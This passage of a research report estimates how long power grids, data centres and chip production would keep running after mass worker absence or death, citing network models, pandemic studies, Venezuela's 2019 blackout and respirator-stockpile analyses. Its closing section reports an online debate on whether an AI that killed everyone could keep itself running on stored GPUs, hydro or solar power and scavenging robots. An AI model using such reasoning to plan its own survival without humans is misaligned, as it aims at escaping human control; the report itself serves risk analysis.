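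For networks with random links, the threshold depends on the average number of links per point. With an average of four, a single network keeps a large connected cluster until it has lost 75 per cent of its points, while the interdependent pair collapses at about 39 per cent. Just before the collapse, 31 per cent of the original points are still working, and just after it almost none are. A single network with the same initial losses would still have about 54 per cent of its points connected.

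This result and its thresholds come from mathematics and computer simulation, not from measurements of real grids. The version published in *Nature* in 2010 used Italy's blackout of September 2003 only as an illustration. The model contains no workers, although a power station without a crew could count as a failed point. It also leaves out backups, whereas real control centres have batteries and generators. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with the same title, also covers networks that are only partly interdependent. When few enough points depend on a partner, the collapse becomes gradual again.

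Joost Santos and several co-authors have used economic data to study worker absence directly. Their measure is inoperability, the share of its normal output that an industry fails to produce. Orsi and Santos (2009), in *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia*, updated it at each time step with the equation

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A*q(t) + c*(t) − q(t)]

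Here *q* is the inoperability of each industry, *A\** is how much the industries depend on one another, *c\** is the outside disruption and *K* is how fast each industry adjusts. In simulated four-week influenza pandemics that infected 15, 25 or 35 per cent of Virginians, inoperability in the worst-hit industry peaked at about 14, 24 or 34 per cent respectively. Inoperability rose almost in proportion to infections, with no sign of a threshold.

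The model could hardly have produced a sudden failure, because its equation is linear, so doubling the disruption doubles its effect. The researchers took the links between industries from official US economic accounts, and worker absence from FluWorkLoss, a tool made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also gave each industry a "reliance on workforce", which was 81 per cent for a category that included federal employees and 4 per cent for real estate. These shares seem to reflect earnings relative to output, which is a poor guide to how a power station would fare. It can't run without its operators, even though their wages may be a small part of its costs.

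The Virginia study also assumed that everyone returned to work on day 28. Later versions covered longer disruptions. *A stochastic recovery model of influenza pandemic effects on interdependent workforce systems* (El Haimar and Santos, 2015) added a second wave of influenza in the Washington area, and *Epidemiological and economic impact of COVID-19 in the US* (Chen, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) counted deaths as well as illness and lockdowns. Neither tested the permanent loss of a large share of the workforce.

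The third approach accounts for which supplies an industry can do without. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020) modelled 55 British industries during the first COVID-19 lockdown, using an international database of trade between industries. Thirty industry analysts judged whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. A steelworks, for example, needs iron and energy but can manage without restaurants. In the model, each industry produces the smallest of three amounts: what its workers can make, what its stocks of critical inputs allow, and what customers want.

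The results depended heavily on how many inputs were treated as critical. If all of them were, total output fell by roughly 70 per cent after six months of lockdown. With the analysts' ratings, it fell by about 26 per cent after two months. The version that treated every input as critical made predictions of which industries would lose jobs that were negatively correlated with what happened in Washington state. The main version's predictions had a correlation of 0.44, or 0.66 when larger industries were given more weight.

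This is the most realistic of the three theories for a short crisis because it allows both gradual decline and sudden stops, although only missing supplies cause the stops. Pichler and colleagues assumed that an industry with half its workers could make half its normal output, which isn't true of a plant below minimum staffing. Their ratings also cover only two months. A power station can run that long without replacement turbine parts but not indefinitely, so a longer crisis would move the economy closer to the 70 per cent case.

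### Venezuela's slow decline and sudden blackout

Venezuela's state power company, Corpoelec, is a rare example of a national grid operator losing much of its skilled workforce. Real Instituto Elcano's *Blackouts in Venezuela* quotes a leader of the electricity workers' union as saying that almost half of the company's skilled employees had left the country because their pay barely covered the bus fare to work. In Argus's *Blackouts cut Venezuela Mar oil output* (2019), a board member of the union federation said that nearly 30,000 skilled technicians had left since 2017 and that unskilled political appointees had replaced them. Both figures are union claims, not published staffing records.

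Venezuela's grid got worse for years without failing completely. It had rolling blackouts after a drought in 2010, and by early 2019 power cuts lasting hours happened almost daily somewhere in the country, according to T&D World. An internal ministry report put generation in October 2018 at around a third of capacity. The hydroelectric turbines badly needed maintenance, but Caracas Chronicles' *Nationwide Blackout in Venezuela* (2019) explains that the power company couldn't shut them down for it because there was too little other generation to replace them.

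On 7 March 2019, power failed in all 23 of Venezuela's states. Real Instituto Elcano reports that the blackout lasted more than five days in most of the country, while Dialogue Earth gives 72 hours. The most likely trigger was a bush fire that disabled one of the main lines from the Guri dam, which supplied about 80 per cent of the country's electricity, and the other lines then became overloaded. Chatham House treats the fire as unconfirmed. Two engineers said that routine clearing of vegetation under the lines had stopped three years earlier. A regional company had once used helicopters to watch for fires, but workers told the Associated Press (2019) that no working rapid-response system remained.

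Attempts to restore power caused further damage. Several transformers exploded, and more blackouts followed from 25 March. IHS Markit, a research company, says unskilled workers damaged generators, lines and transformers by repeatedly trying to restart the system. A Corpoelec official told Argus that only 6 of the company's 34 gigawatts of capacity were working at the end of March.

The blackout also shows how systems depend on each other. Most of the oil industry relied on the grid, and early internal estimates suggested that average oil output in March could be half of February's. Many of the power stations that should have replaced Guri were short of fuel. At least 26 people died in hospitals as dialysis machines and ventilators failed. When the water pumps stopped, people collected water from leaking drainage pipes. Nobody seems to have counted how many utility workers fell ill as a result.

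It is hard to say how much of this came from losing staff, because Corpoelec had also lost much of its money. The government had kept electricity prices frozen since 2002 despite hyperinflation, and customers paid about a fifth of the cost of their power. Corruption diverted investment, and American sanctions worsened a fuel shortage. President Nicolás Maduro blamed the United States, saying it had attacked the dam's control system, but Venezuelan energy experts rejected this, partly because the system wasn't connected to the internet.

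If vegetation clearing stopped in about 2016, the departure of technicians from 2017 onwards can't have been the original cause. Earlier departures might have been, but so might a lack of money. The case for blaming staff loss is stronger for the restoration, when people without the necessary skills reportedly broke equipment that the fire had left intact.

Venezuela's grid came back but never fully recovered. In September 2026, *La crisis eléctrica de Venezuela empeora pese a promesas de inversiones* (Jijón, 2026) described daily power cuts that were growing longer. Experts in *Expertos advierten que estabilizar el sistema eléctrico en Venezuela tomará de tres* (Confirmado, 2026) thought stabilising the system would take three to five years. Two earthquakes in June had also knocked out substations (Maracara, *El Sistema Eléctrico Nacional lleva años agrietado en sus cimientos*, 2026), so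 not all of the 2026 outages are due to long-term decline. The grid had reportedly lost almost half its skilled staff by 2019, but it was still supplying power in 2026, though badly.

### A nuclear plant with less than half its staff

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine lost an even larger share of its workers. It had more than 11,000 employees before Russian forces seized it in March 2022. In February 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps inspectors there, reported that the plant had about 4,500. Many had left, and the Russian operator had just barred those who still worked for Ukraine's nuclear company from the site. The IAEA has repeatedly raised concerns about the shortage of experienced staff and reduced maintenance.

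The plant stopped generating electricity because fighting had repeatedly damaged the power lines, not because it lost staff. By the time the last of its six reactors shut down in September 2022, its supply to the grid had fallen from thousands of megawatts to zero. A reactor in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below boiling point, needs fewer people than one at full power, and its fuel gives off less heat each month. So the plant could lose more than half its workforce without a nuclear accident, though this doesn't show that 4,500 people could have run six reactors.

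### How a system can decline gradually

Before a plant reaches its failure threshold, managers can combine crews at fewer plants, do only the most important work and ration the remaining output. Corpoelec rationed power in April 2019 by cutting off areas in turn. During the blackout that March, it had kept some local grids running by isolating them from the overloaded lines.

Lower demand also helps by leaving more scarce goods for industry. When Pichler and colleagues removed the fall in consumer demand from their model but kept the worker shortages, total output was about 5 per cent lower, because households competed with factories for the same goods and some factories ran out of critical inputs. The much larger fall in demand after mass deaths could likewise leave more fuel and spare parts for the plants still running.

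Some work is also easy to divide among the remaining workers. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, many Liberian farm workers feared infection, and ALLFED reports that rice yields fell by 12 per cent nationally and by up to 25 per cent in the worst-hit districts. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, has to shut down completely if it has fewer operators than the legal minimum.

Whether a plant can replace lost workers depends on how fast it loses them. Suppose a plant has 20 operators and can train four new ones a year. If it loses ten over five years, it can replace them all. If it loses ten in two months, it won't have finished training anyone by then, and only ten operators will be left to teach replacements.

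Postponing maintenance makes the decline look less severe than it is. In Venezuela, the decision to stop clearing vegetation would have looked harmless in each month without a fire, even as the grid became steadily more vulnerable to failure.

### Which systems fit which pattern

The table gives a judgement for each kind of system, based on these cases and on how the systems work.

| System | Likely pattern | Main reason |
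|---|---|---|
| Single power station | Sudden | It needs a minimum crew |
| Large grid | Growing shortages, with a risk of sudden collapse | Plants can replace one another, but a fault can spread between them |
| Local line repairs | Gradual | Each lost crew makes the queue longer |
| Data centre | Gradual for servers, sudden for cooling and power | Servers fail one by one but share the same pumps and switchgear |
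| Advanced chip production | Sudden, after stocks run out | Every wafer needs every step |
| Farming | Mostly gradual | Each field can produce something on its own |

No study has measured what percentage of its workers a society would have to lose for all its systems to fail. There may be no single percentage, because the effect also depends on which workers are missing, how quickly they were lost and whether they will return.

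## Could protected crews keep essential systems running?

Protecting the few workers a plant can't run without could prevent many of these failures. This looks feasible for a few months in control rooms and some power stations, even in a very deadly pandemic, but protecting everyone those crews depend on would be much harder.

The fullest study of the problem is *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025), from ALLFED and the research organisation Oxford Biosecurity Group. It estimates that the United States could quickly find only about a fifth of the high-grade respirators its most essential workers would need.

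### Seven million respirators for 27 million workers

The study builds on an earlier analysis of a pandemic as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. In such a pandemic, disposable N95 masks would not keep indoor workers safe. Workers would need either elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubbery masks with replaceable filters, or powered respirators, which use a fan to supply filtered air.

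Few of the numbers in the calculation are known exactly, so the team gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the result. The spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is. The simulation estimates demand by multiplying the number of vital workers by the share who need a high-grade respirator (70 to 100 per cent) and by the number of respirators each would use (one to two). It covers the first three months, to allow time for factories to increase production.

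| Modelled quantity | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Vital workers | 27 million | 14–48 million |
| High-grade respirators they would need | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| Respirators in national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| All respirators quickly available | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |

These figures are from 2025. In a revised version of the paper with the same title, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2026) still concluded that demand would far exceed stockpiles.

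The finding of a shortage looks robust, because even the highest supply estimate is below the lowest demand estimate. The supply figure is less certain. About 4.8 million of the 7.1 million respirators are elastomeric respirators in private workplaces, a number the team extrapolated from a survey of employers by assuming one to four respirators per user. Someone would also have to find the respirators, collect them and take them to the right people.

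Larger stockpiles would help, but Walker, Toner and colleagues found in *Personal protective equipment stockpile practices* that even the recommended improvements fall short of what a reasonable worst-case pandemic would require. *Innovate and Stockpile* proposes that some critical workers keep durable equipment at home or in local offices, which would avoid the delay in distributing it.

The team also looked for weak points in five industries: food, water, energy, telecommunications and protective equipment. They read plans and papers and interviewed eight people, four of whom had experience managing operations. These findings are more tentative because the team interviewed fewer than two people per industry.

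### Who counts as vital

The size of the shortage depends heavily on who counts as a vital worker. Mulhall and colleagues define vital workers as the smallest workforce that could keep society's basic functions going, excluding people who can work from home. They used a low figure of 14 million workers and a high figure of 45 million.

| Group | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
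| Food and farming | 5.7 million | 11 million |
| Health care | 3.3 million | 17 million |
| Everyone else | 5.0 million | 16.7 million |
| Total | 14 million | 45 million |

Health care accounts for nearly half of the difference. The narrow definition assumes that hospitals postpone non-urgent care, restaurants and food shops close, and drivers deliver food to people's homes.

Under the narrow definition, if 70 per cent of workers needed one high-grade respirator each, the 7.1 million available would cover 72 per cent of the 9.8 million required. Under the broad definition, if every worker needed two, the same supply would cover 8 per cent of the 90 million required.

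A shortage this large needn't stop the grid. The narrow definition includes 660,000 energy workers, 110,000 water workers and 1.6 million telecommunications workers. Giving each of them two respirators would take about 4.7 million, leaving only 2.4 million for the 5.7 million food workers. Some food workers work in crowded plants where infections spread easily, and American meat processing fell by as much as 40 per cent during COVID-19.

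The government could instead protect respirator factories first. The study estimates that this would take 270,000 respirators, including those for the delivery, telecommunications and energy workers the factories rely on. The national stockpile holds about 440,000. However, the estimate assumes that 1 to 10 per cent of energy workers would be enough, because making and delivering respirators uses little of the country's energy. A grid's workforce can't shrink that far, because a control room needs a minimum crew however little power the grid supplies.

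Chip production barely features in these plans. In critical manufacturing other than protective equipment, the narrow definition keeps only 10 per cent of essential workers, or 180,000 people, to support the delivery of basic needs. It also halves the energy workforce, on the grounds that businesses would use much less power. The plans leave most upstream suppliers for later, and the researchers say that fuel extraction and refining need more study. A country could therefore carry out the plan and keep its people supplied with food and water while its fabs stood idle and rationing cut power to its data centres.

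### What could be ready within weeks

Respirators are only one way to protect a crew. The table gives a judgement of how much of each measure a country with few preparations could put in place within weeks.

| Measure | Ready within weeks? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Living on site | Yes, for small crews | Beds, supplies and willing workers |
| Separate or rotating teams | Yes | Enough qualified people for two crews |
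| Respirators from other workplaces | Partly | Finding and moving them |
| Improvised air filters | In some key rooms | Fans and filters |
| Germicidal light | Only where equipment is at hand | Supply and safe installation |
| Retired staff | Some recent retirees | Health, certification and changed equipment |
| Emergency training | For simple tasks | Specialist jobs take months or years to learn |

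Several grid operators used sequestration in 2020, and it needs little new technology. Mulhall and colleagues suggest using hotels as well as trailers. Bad housing can increase the danger, though. During COVID-19, migrant farm workers in crowded on-site accommodation had more infections and more preventable deaths.

Rotating shifts are even quicker to arrange. Amona, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Essential Workers at Risk*, tested them with SAFE-ABM, a simulation of 10,000 people who live in 2,000 families and meet at work and school. Restrictions begin after day 14, and the simulation ends on day 120. In the rotation scenarios, half the essential workers go to work one week and the other half the next, while everyone else stays at home.

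In the simulation, a person with symptoms has a 1 to 2 per cent chance of dying each day and a 3 to 7 per cent chance of recovering. At the midpoints of these ranges, about 23 per cent of people with symptoms eventually die (1.5 / (1.5 + 5)).

| Policy | Average deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 1,745 |
| Schools closed | 1,764 |
| Only essential workers go out | 1,661 |
| Essential workers alternate weeks | 1,260 |
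| Alternating weeks, with quarantine for sick workers | 1,215 |

Having essential workers alternate weeks reduced deaths by 24 per cent compared with sending them all out. Adding quarantine made no statistically significant difference. Even with rotation, at least 69 per cent of people caught the disease, counting those who recovered and those who died.

The researchers didn't fit the model to a real epidemic, so the ranking of policies is more useful than the exact numbers. The model counts deaths in the whole population and doesn't show whether any workplace would have enough staff. A plant that has 20 operators and needs 10 at a time could form two crews, but a single illness would leave one crew short.

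Mulhall and colleagues cite research suggesting that, at the peak of an epidemic, sharing the work among existing employees instead of hiring replacements can double the available labour, because new recruits bring in infections from outside. They also recommend training existing employees in critical tasks, since this approach only works if employees can do each other's jobs.

Cleaner air would take longer to provide on a large scale. In *Emergency Deployment of In-Room Air Filtration Systems for Pandemic Resilience*, Ng, Scott and colleagues (2025) modelled the use of improvised filters to supply ten times as much clean air as COVID-era guidance called for. The filters included Corsi-Rosenthal boxes, made by taping air filters to a household fan. Northern America and northern and eastern Europe would take about a year to protect nearly all their critical workplaces, and the whole world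 about five years. A single control room could have its filters much sooner if someone nearby had the parts.

Germicidal ultraviolet light can disable viruses in the air. The established type shines across the upper part of a room, away from people. Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* judges it cost-effective and safe if correctly installed. Far-UVC, a type that can shine directly on people, still costs too much for mass use. ALLFED describes both types as almost absent from workplaces, so few crews could rely on them in the first weeks.

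Retired staff could fill some gaps sooner than new recruits could. One objection to recalling them in 2020 was their age, which would matter less if a disease killed younger adults just as often.

### Would they come to work?

Protective measures help only if workers come to work. Barnett, Levine and colleagues surveyed 586 American ambulance workers in May and June 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic, for *Gauging U.S. Emergency Medical Services Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* (2010). In the survey, 93 per cent said they would report for work if their employer required it, but only 48 per cent said they would if they thought they might infect the people they lived with.

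Living on site removes that risk but separates workers from relatives who may need them. In the same survey, 63 per cent of respondents had family nearby who relied on them for support. Half said they would respond to an emergency in another community if it meant moving for a week or more. Only 37 per cent would do so if they were likely to fall ill there, which suggests that mutual assistance might fall short.

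Fear could stop a plant that would keep running if illness were the only problem. Suppose the plant with 20 operators loses six to illness or death. It needs ten to run, so the remaining 14 are enough. But if only 48 per cent of the 14 are willing to come in, it has about seven, which is too few. The 48 per cent figure comes from ambulance workers facing influenza, and operators facing mass deaths might behave quite differently.

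Willingness to work during a pandemic varies widely between surveys. *Healthcare workers' willingness to work during an influenza pandemic* (Aoyagi, Beck and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found results from 23.1 per cent, among community nurses in Hong Kong, to 95.8 per cent, among American medical students considering an imaginary pandemic. The results differed too much to average. People tended to be less willing when the survey described the danger in detail. In one study, willingness fell from over 75 per cent to under 55 per cent as simulated disasters unfolded.

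In the review, workers who felt safe at work had 4.4 times the odds of being willing to come in, while those with childcare duties had 0.62 times the odds. If half of a comparison group were willing, that would correspond to 82 per cent of workers who felt safe and 38 per cent of those with childcare duties. These are associations, so providing respirators or childcare might not raise willingness by that much.

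Health workers may be a poor guide to how engineers would behave, since they chose jobs that involve sick people. *The analysis of factors affecting municipal employees’ willingness to report to work* covers local government staff. In an influenza pandemic, about 11 per cent of them would probably stay away from a required shift and 20 per cent from a voluntary one. *Frontline Healthcare Workers’ Knowledge and Perception of COVID-19, and Willingness to Work* reports a higher figure from Nepal, where 36 per cent of health workers surveyed during the COVID-19 pandemic were unwilling to work and protective equipment was scarce.

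Ebola provides evidence of people's actual behaviour rather than their stated intentions. Fear of infection was a main reason Liberian rice yields fell, even though Ebola infected far fewer people than COVID-19. A disease that was both deadly and widespread could keep many more people at home.

### How long a crew could stay inside

A small crew can stockpile enough food and drinking water for several weeks. New York's grid operator housed 37 people for eight weeks. At a kilogram of food and four litres of drinking water per person per day, they would need about two tonnes of food and eight of water, which one lorry could deliver in advance. A fab housing 4,000 people for 90 days would need 360 tonnes of food and 1,440 tonnes of drinking water, plus far more water for washing, so it would almost certainly depend on regular deliveries or a working public water supply.

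Isolation is also hard to bear. PJM's dispatchers stayed isolated for 11 weeks in 2020, but hospitals and food shops outside were still working. Isolation is harder to maintain with a large workforce or without workers' consent. ALLFED cites the protests that followed the lockdown of a 200,000-worker iPhone factory in China. Mulhall and colleagues recommend generous pay, good housing, protection from exploitation and remote mental health support. But money may not persuade someone whose children are ill, and bringing families on site would mean more people to feed and more ways for the disease to get in.

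Changing crews between waves of infection would make a long stay easier, if the second crew was still willing to leave home. Even a well-isolated crew might have to let in an outside specialist for some repairs.

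## How long would computing last at different death tolls?

If 40 per cent of workers stayed away for a few weeks and then mostly returned, grids and data centres would probably keep running even without protected crews. If nearly everyone died, most computing would stop within about a week. The effect of permanently losing half the workforce is much harder to predict. Large-scale computing might end within months or continue for many years at a reduced level.

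The tables below show the likely course of each case. Entries marked "modelled" come from a simulation, those marked "estimated" are judgements based on engineering figures or partial evidence, and those marked "assumed" have little evidence to support them. No entry is marked "measured", because no modern grid or chip industry has lost workers on this scale so quickly.

### Forty per cent away for a few weeks

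| Layer | Likely course | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Runs throughout, with some local power cuts | Modelled up to about 29 per cent absence nationally, estimated beyond that |
| Data centres | Run throughout, with a backlog of repairs | Estimated |
| Chip supply | Some plants lose several weeks' output, then recover over months | Estimated |

American official planning extends roughly to a repeat of the 1918 influenza, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took as its worst case. DHS repeated federal advice to prepare for up to 40 per cent of staff to be absent for up to two weeks. It thought a disease was very unlikely to hit the whole country at once, so some regions would be better staffed than others.

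The grid coped in the Fear-40 simulation, where absence among energy workers peaked at 28.6 per cent. The simulation assumes that large coal plants shut down at 35 per cent absence and nuclear plants at 50 per cent, so if 40 per cent of workers were absent everywhere, every large coal plant in the United States would stop while nuclear plants kept running. Coal supplies about a sixth of American electricity. Lower demand and spare gas plants would probably cover most of the gap, but regions that burn a lot of coal might need rolling power cuts in a cold week.

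Data centres would fall behind on repairs without losing much capacity. If GPU faults were as frequent as in Meta's Llama 3 training job, and each one stopped an eight-GPU server, about 8 per cent of servers would fail in six weeks. If technicians were already fully occupied and 40 per cent were absent, about 3 per cent of servers would be waiting for repair at the end of that period. The remaining staff could clear some of that backlog by working overtime.

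Chip supply would fall first, probably at packaging and testing plants. In 2021, King Yuan expected to lose about a third of a month's output when 30 per cent of its employees were off work for two weeks. Companies with small stocks of chips would notice the shortage within weeks, but it would not affect computers already running.

### Half the workforce dead within months

| Layer | Likely course | Basis |
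|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Rationing within weeks, then months to many years of reduced supply | Estimated |
| Data centres given priority | Run for years with a shrinking stock of GPUs | Assumed, because governments might not give them power or staff |
| Other data centres | Many close within weeks or months | Estimated |
| Chip supply | Advanced production stops within weeks and takes years to restart | Estimated |

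Chip supply would again fail first. A fab needs every step to work, and losing half the staff at random would probably leave at least one essential task that no survivor knew how to do. Pooling the survivors at one fab might not be enough, because its suppliers of gases, chemicals and spare parts would also have lost half their people.

Existing GPUs would last much longer than chip production. If technicians kept everything else in repair and 9 per cent of GPUs failed each year, about 62 per cent would still work after five years, though older GPUs may fail faster. A shortage of electricity would probably limit computing more than GPU failures, because a government without enough power would have strong reasons to supply hospitals, water pumps and food plants before data centres.

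### Why half is the hardest case to predict

Losing half the workforce is far beyond what planners have studied. The 1918 influenza killed about 675,000 Americans, well under 1 per cent of the population, and DHS estimated that a severe pandemic would cost at most 4.25 per cent of a year's GDP. Mulhall and colleagues assume a much worse disease, but their calculations cover only the first three months. They still consider a collapse possible, and recommend backup plans to meet basic needs if infrastructure fails.

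The telephone-network model that accompanied Fear-40 shows a faint sign of permanent loss. The damaged share of the network settled at 0.28 per cent after the pandemic, up from 0.27 per cent, because some workers never came back. But very few workers died in that simulation, so it is almost no guide to the effect of losing half of them.

A simple ratio shows why small differences could decide the outcome:

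R = (s · w) / (d · m)

Here *s* is the share of workers who survive, *w* is the share of survivors who come to work, *d* is electricity demand as a share of normal, and *m* is the share of the usual staff needed to meet normal demand. The grid has enough workers if R is at least 1.

As an invented example, suppose half the workers survive and all of them come in, demand falls to 60 per cent of normal, and the grid could meet normal demand with 70 per cent of its usual staff. R is then 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.7), or 1.19, so there are enough workers. If only 70 per cent of the survivors come in, R falls to 0.83. If the government then rations demand down to 40 per cent of normal, R rises to 1.25. R is calculated as if workers were interchangeable and every crew could shrink with demand, but a control room's crew can't.

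Which workers survive matters as much as how many. An outbreak that killed most of a region's control-room staff could stop the grid there even if most line crews survived. If it instead killed half the line crews and spared the control-room staff, the power would stay on at first, but repairs would take longer and longer.

The speed of the deaths matters too, partly because survivors also fall ill. If half the workers had died and another fifth were sick at the peak, only 30 per cent would be available. In the earlier example of a plant with 20 operators, having 30 rather than 50 per cent available cuts the chance of having enough operators from 59 to 5 per cent. A grid could therefore collapse in the worst fortnight even if the survivors could have run it once they recovered. Slower deaths would give managers time to train replacements and close plants in an orderly way.

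Governments could order people and fuel to where they were most needed, but Venezuela shows the limits of this. IHS Markit reported that the power system still lacked spare parts and experienced technicians after the military took charge of it. A single line connected the eastern hydro plants to the rest of the country, and two of its three substations were failing regularly. IHS Markit considered a months-long nationwide blackout unlikely but realistic. According to Real Instituto Elcano, the country also lacked pipelines to bring gas to its power stations, so it burned too much diesel, which damaged the stations.

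A better-organised government might do much more by moving surviving operators to the most useful plants, reserving fuel for those plants and suspending certification rules. Nobody has tested whether a government that had lost half its staff could do this.

### Nearly everyone dead

| Layer | Likely course | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | A day or two in most of the United States, perhaps a week or more on grids that run mainly on hydro | Estimated |
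| Data centres that rely on the grid | One to three days longer, on diesel | Estimated |
| Chip supply | Stops when the power fails, if machine faults haven't stopped it already | Estimated |
| Timing of the deaths | Nearly all workers leave their posts at about the same time | Assumed |

In this case the grid would probably fail first, and its failure would stop the fabs. A typical American data centre would run for two to five days, with one or two days on grid power and then one to three on diesel. Some would stop sooner because a generator didn't start or a cooling fault shut down the servers.

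These estimates depend heavily on how quickly people die. If the deaths were spread over several weeks, the last operators might keep the power on in a few areas for months, as in Una's slower scenario. But few operators would be left. If 98 per cent of the 155 people in ERCOT's system-operations department died, three would remain, and they might be looking for food instead of running the grid.

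### Data centres with their own power plants

A data centre that makes its own electricity could outlast the grid. Few data centres made their own in 2026, although many more were planned to. In *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis for the research company Cleanview, Thomas identified 59 American data-centre projects intended to generate a total of about 90 gigawatts on site. Only four, with about 2 gigawatts in total, were operating in mid-2026. Another 49 had neither a working power plant nor one under construction, and 60 per cent of the capacity had only been announced or was in early planning.

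xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis had about 1,500 of the 1,990 megawatts in operation, Stargate Abilene in Texas had 360, and a Vantage site in Virginia had 132. Thomas expected a total of 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, also expected about 3 gigawatts, though they were counting the computing capacity served rather than the generators. Worldwide, Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power in March, with 114 planned. The grid still served most American data-centre demand in June, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026).

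Nearly all of the new on-site plants burn gas. Nobody seems to have published a count of AI data centres that could run on their own solar panels, or on a nearby hydro plant cut off from the grid. Many sites have batteries, but these mostly smooth sudden changes in demand. Meta's planned site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have a 350-megawatt gas plant and 678 megawatt-hours of batteries, enough to store about two hours of the plant's full output. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* describes a smaller Meta battery, beside a solar farm in New Mexico, that can supply 50 megawatts for four hours.

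The table gives engineering estimates for each source if nearly everyone died. They cover the power supply only.

| Source | Fuel | Regular upkeep | Likely time unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Pipeline gas | Inspections and new parts after set running hours | One to three days, until pipeline pressure falls |
| Gas engines | Pipeline gas, sometimes lorry deliveries | Frequent oil, filter and spark-plug changes | One to three days |
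| Fuel cells | Usually pipeline gas | New filters, and new cell stacks after some years | One to three days |
| Solar panels with batteries | None, or some gas | Cleaning, new inverters, battery cooling | Months to years |
| Nearby hydro | River water | Clearing intakes, servicing gates and bearings | Days or weeks, occasionally longer |
| Diesel generators | Deliveries | Oil and filter changes | One to three days |

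Sites that generate their own power from gas would have little advantage over the grid, because they depend on the same pipelines. A site beside a gas field might do better, because wells can flow under their own pressure. Many of the planned sites are in gas-producing regions such as West Texas. But raw gas usually needs cleaning, and the plants that clean it need power and staff.

Even with a steady gas supply, engines need frequent servicing. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) gives the example of a site with 500 engines that each need minor servicing every 2,000 hours. That comes to about 2,190 services a year, or six a day. If servicing stopped and the engines ran continuously, half would be overdue after about six weeks and all of them after twelve. Faults would become more common, though an engine doesn't stop as soon as its service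 is overdue.

Operators install spare generators to cover faults and servicing, and Tom's Hardware notes that the generators also need parts, staff and fuel. Diesel backup sets are less suitable for long use. occamedge notes in *Dark Gigawatts* that a standby rating covers only limited hours of running during an interruption to the normal supply.

AI workloads also strain generators because their power demand can change quickly. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) simulated a site powered only by gas turbines. It concluded that the turbines had enough capacity for peak demand but were unsuitable on their own because the swings could damage them. Batteries or software can smooth these swings, so losing the battery system could put the turbines at risk.

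These plants already have problems even when fully staffed. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports concerns about reliability, and Holbrook and colleagues describe growing labour shortages. Some projects plan for 99 or 99.9 per cent uptime when running without the grid, which allows about 88 or 9 hours of outages a year, respectively. An empty site would stay down after the first outage that needed a person to fix it.

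Solar power with batteries is the best candidate for a long-lived site. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes a design with no grid connection that gets 90 per cent of its electricity from solar panels and 10 per cent from gas. Its example needs 19.7 square miles for panels and 0.12 square miles for batteries. Without gas, the site would lose about a tenth of its energy, mostly in long cloudy spells, when it would have to switch off servers. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) finds that steady daily use wears batteries slowly enough that they might outlast their modelled replacement dates.

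At a site like this, the cooling would probably fail before the power, most likely within weeks or months.

If half the workforce died, the government might want to use private power plants. Texas allows its grid operator to disconnect users of more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. Holbrook and colleagues describe two approved arrangements there in which power plants serving data centres must return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes of an order. It would be harder to get power from a site with no grid connection, though officials could still take its fuel or engineers.

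### One chip or a whole data centre?

People arguing about this online have reached very different answers. One commenter wrote that an AI that killed everyone would soon shut down for lack of electricity. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that electrical infrastructure would last quite a while, especially with no people using it. Gwern said nuclear and hydro plants could run for weeks or months, and solar panels and radioisotope generators could run indefinitely. Radioisotope generators, which power some spacecraft, make electricity from the heat of decaying radioactive material.

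Gwern also argued that AI systems could prepare by storing energy, building their own facilities or shutting down parts of the grid in a controlled way, and that they would need only one working site to start again from. Gwern considered this a poor but real option for an AI. Another commenter later cited these arguments and added that the infrastructure for "a datacenter or two" isn't very complicated.

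The first commenter accepted that the power might last for months, but doubted that an AI could keep itself going after that. The commenter thought that even with 10,000 robots, the AI would find it hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually build new GPUs. Gwern replied that the AI might not need new GPUs for a long time, since millions would be left in warehouses and in transit.

Hydro plants fit Gwern's range better than nuclear reactors do. Two nuclear operators told Una that an unattended reactor would run for only a few days, perhaps a week. Gwern also mentions radioisotope generators, but one like those on recent Mars rovers produces only about 110 watts when new, so a single 130-kilowatt rack would need more than a thousand. The point about leftover GPUs is stronger, because chips in storage aren't exposed to the heat and heavy use that cause the fault rates measured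 in data centres.

In a separate exchange, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagined a much smaller system in which an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann ran on one chip with a solar panel and remotely controlled two robots. The robots would collect more chips and solar cells, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. They could repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

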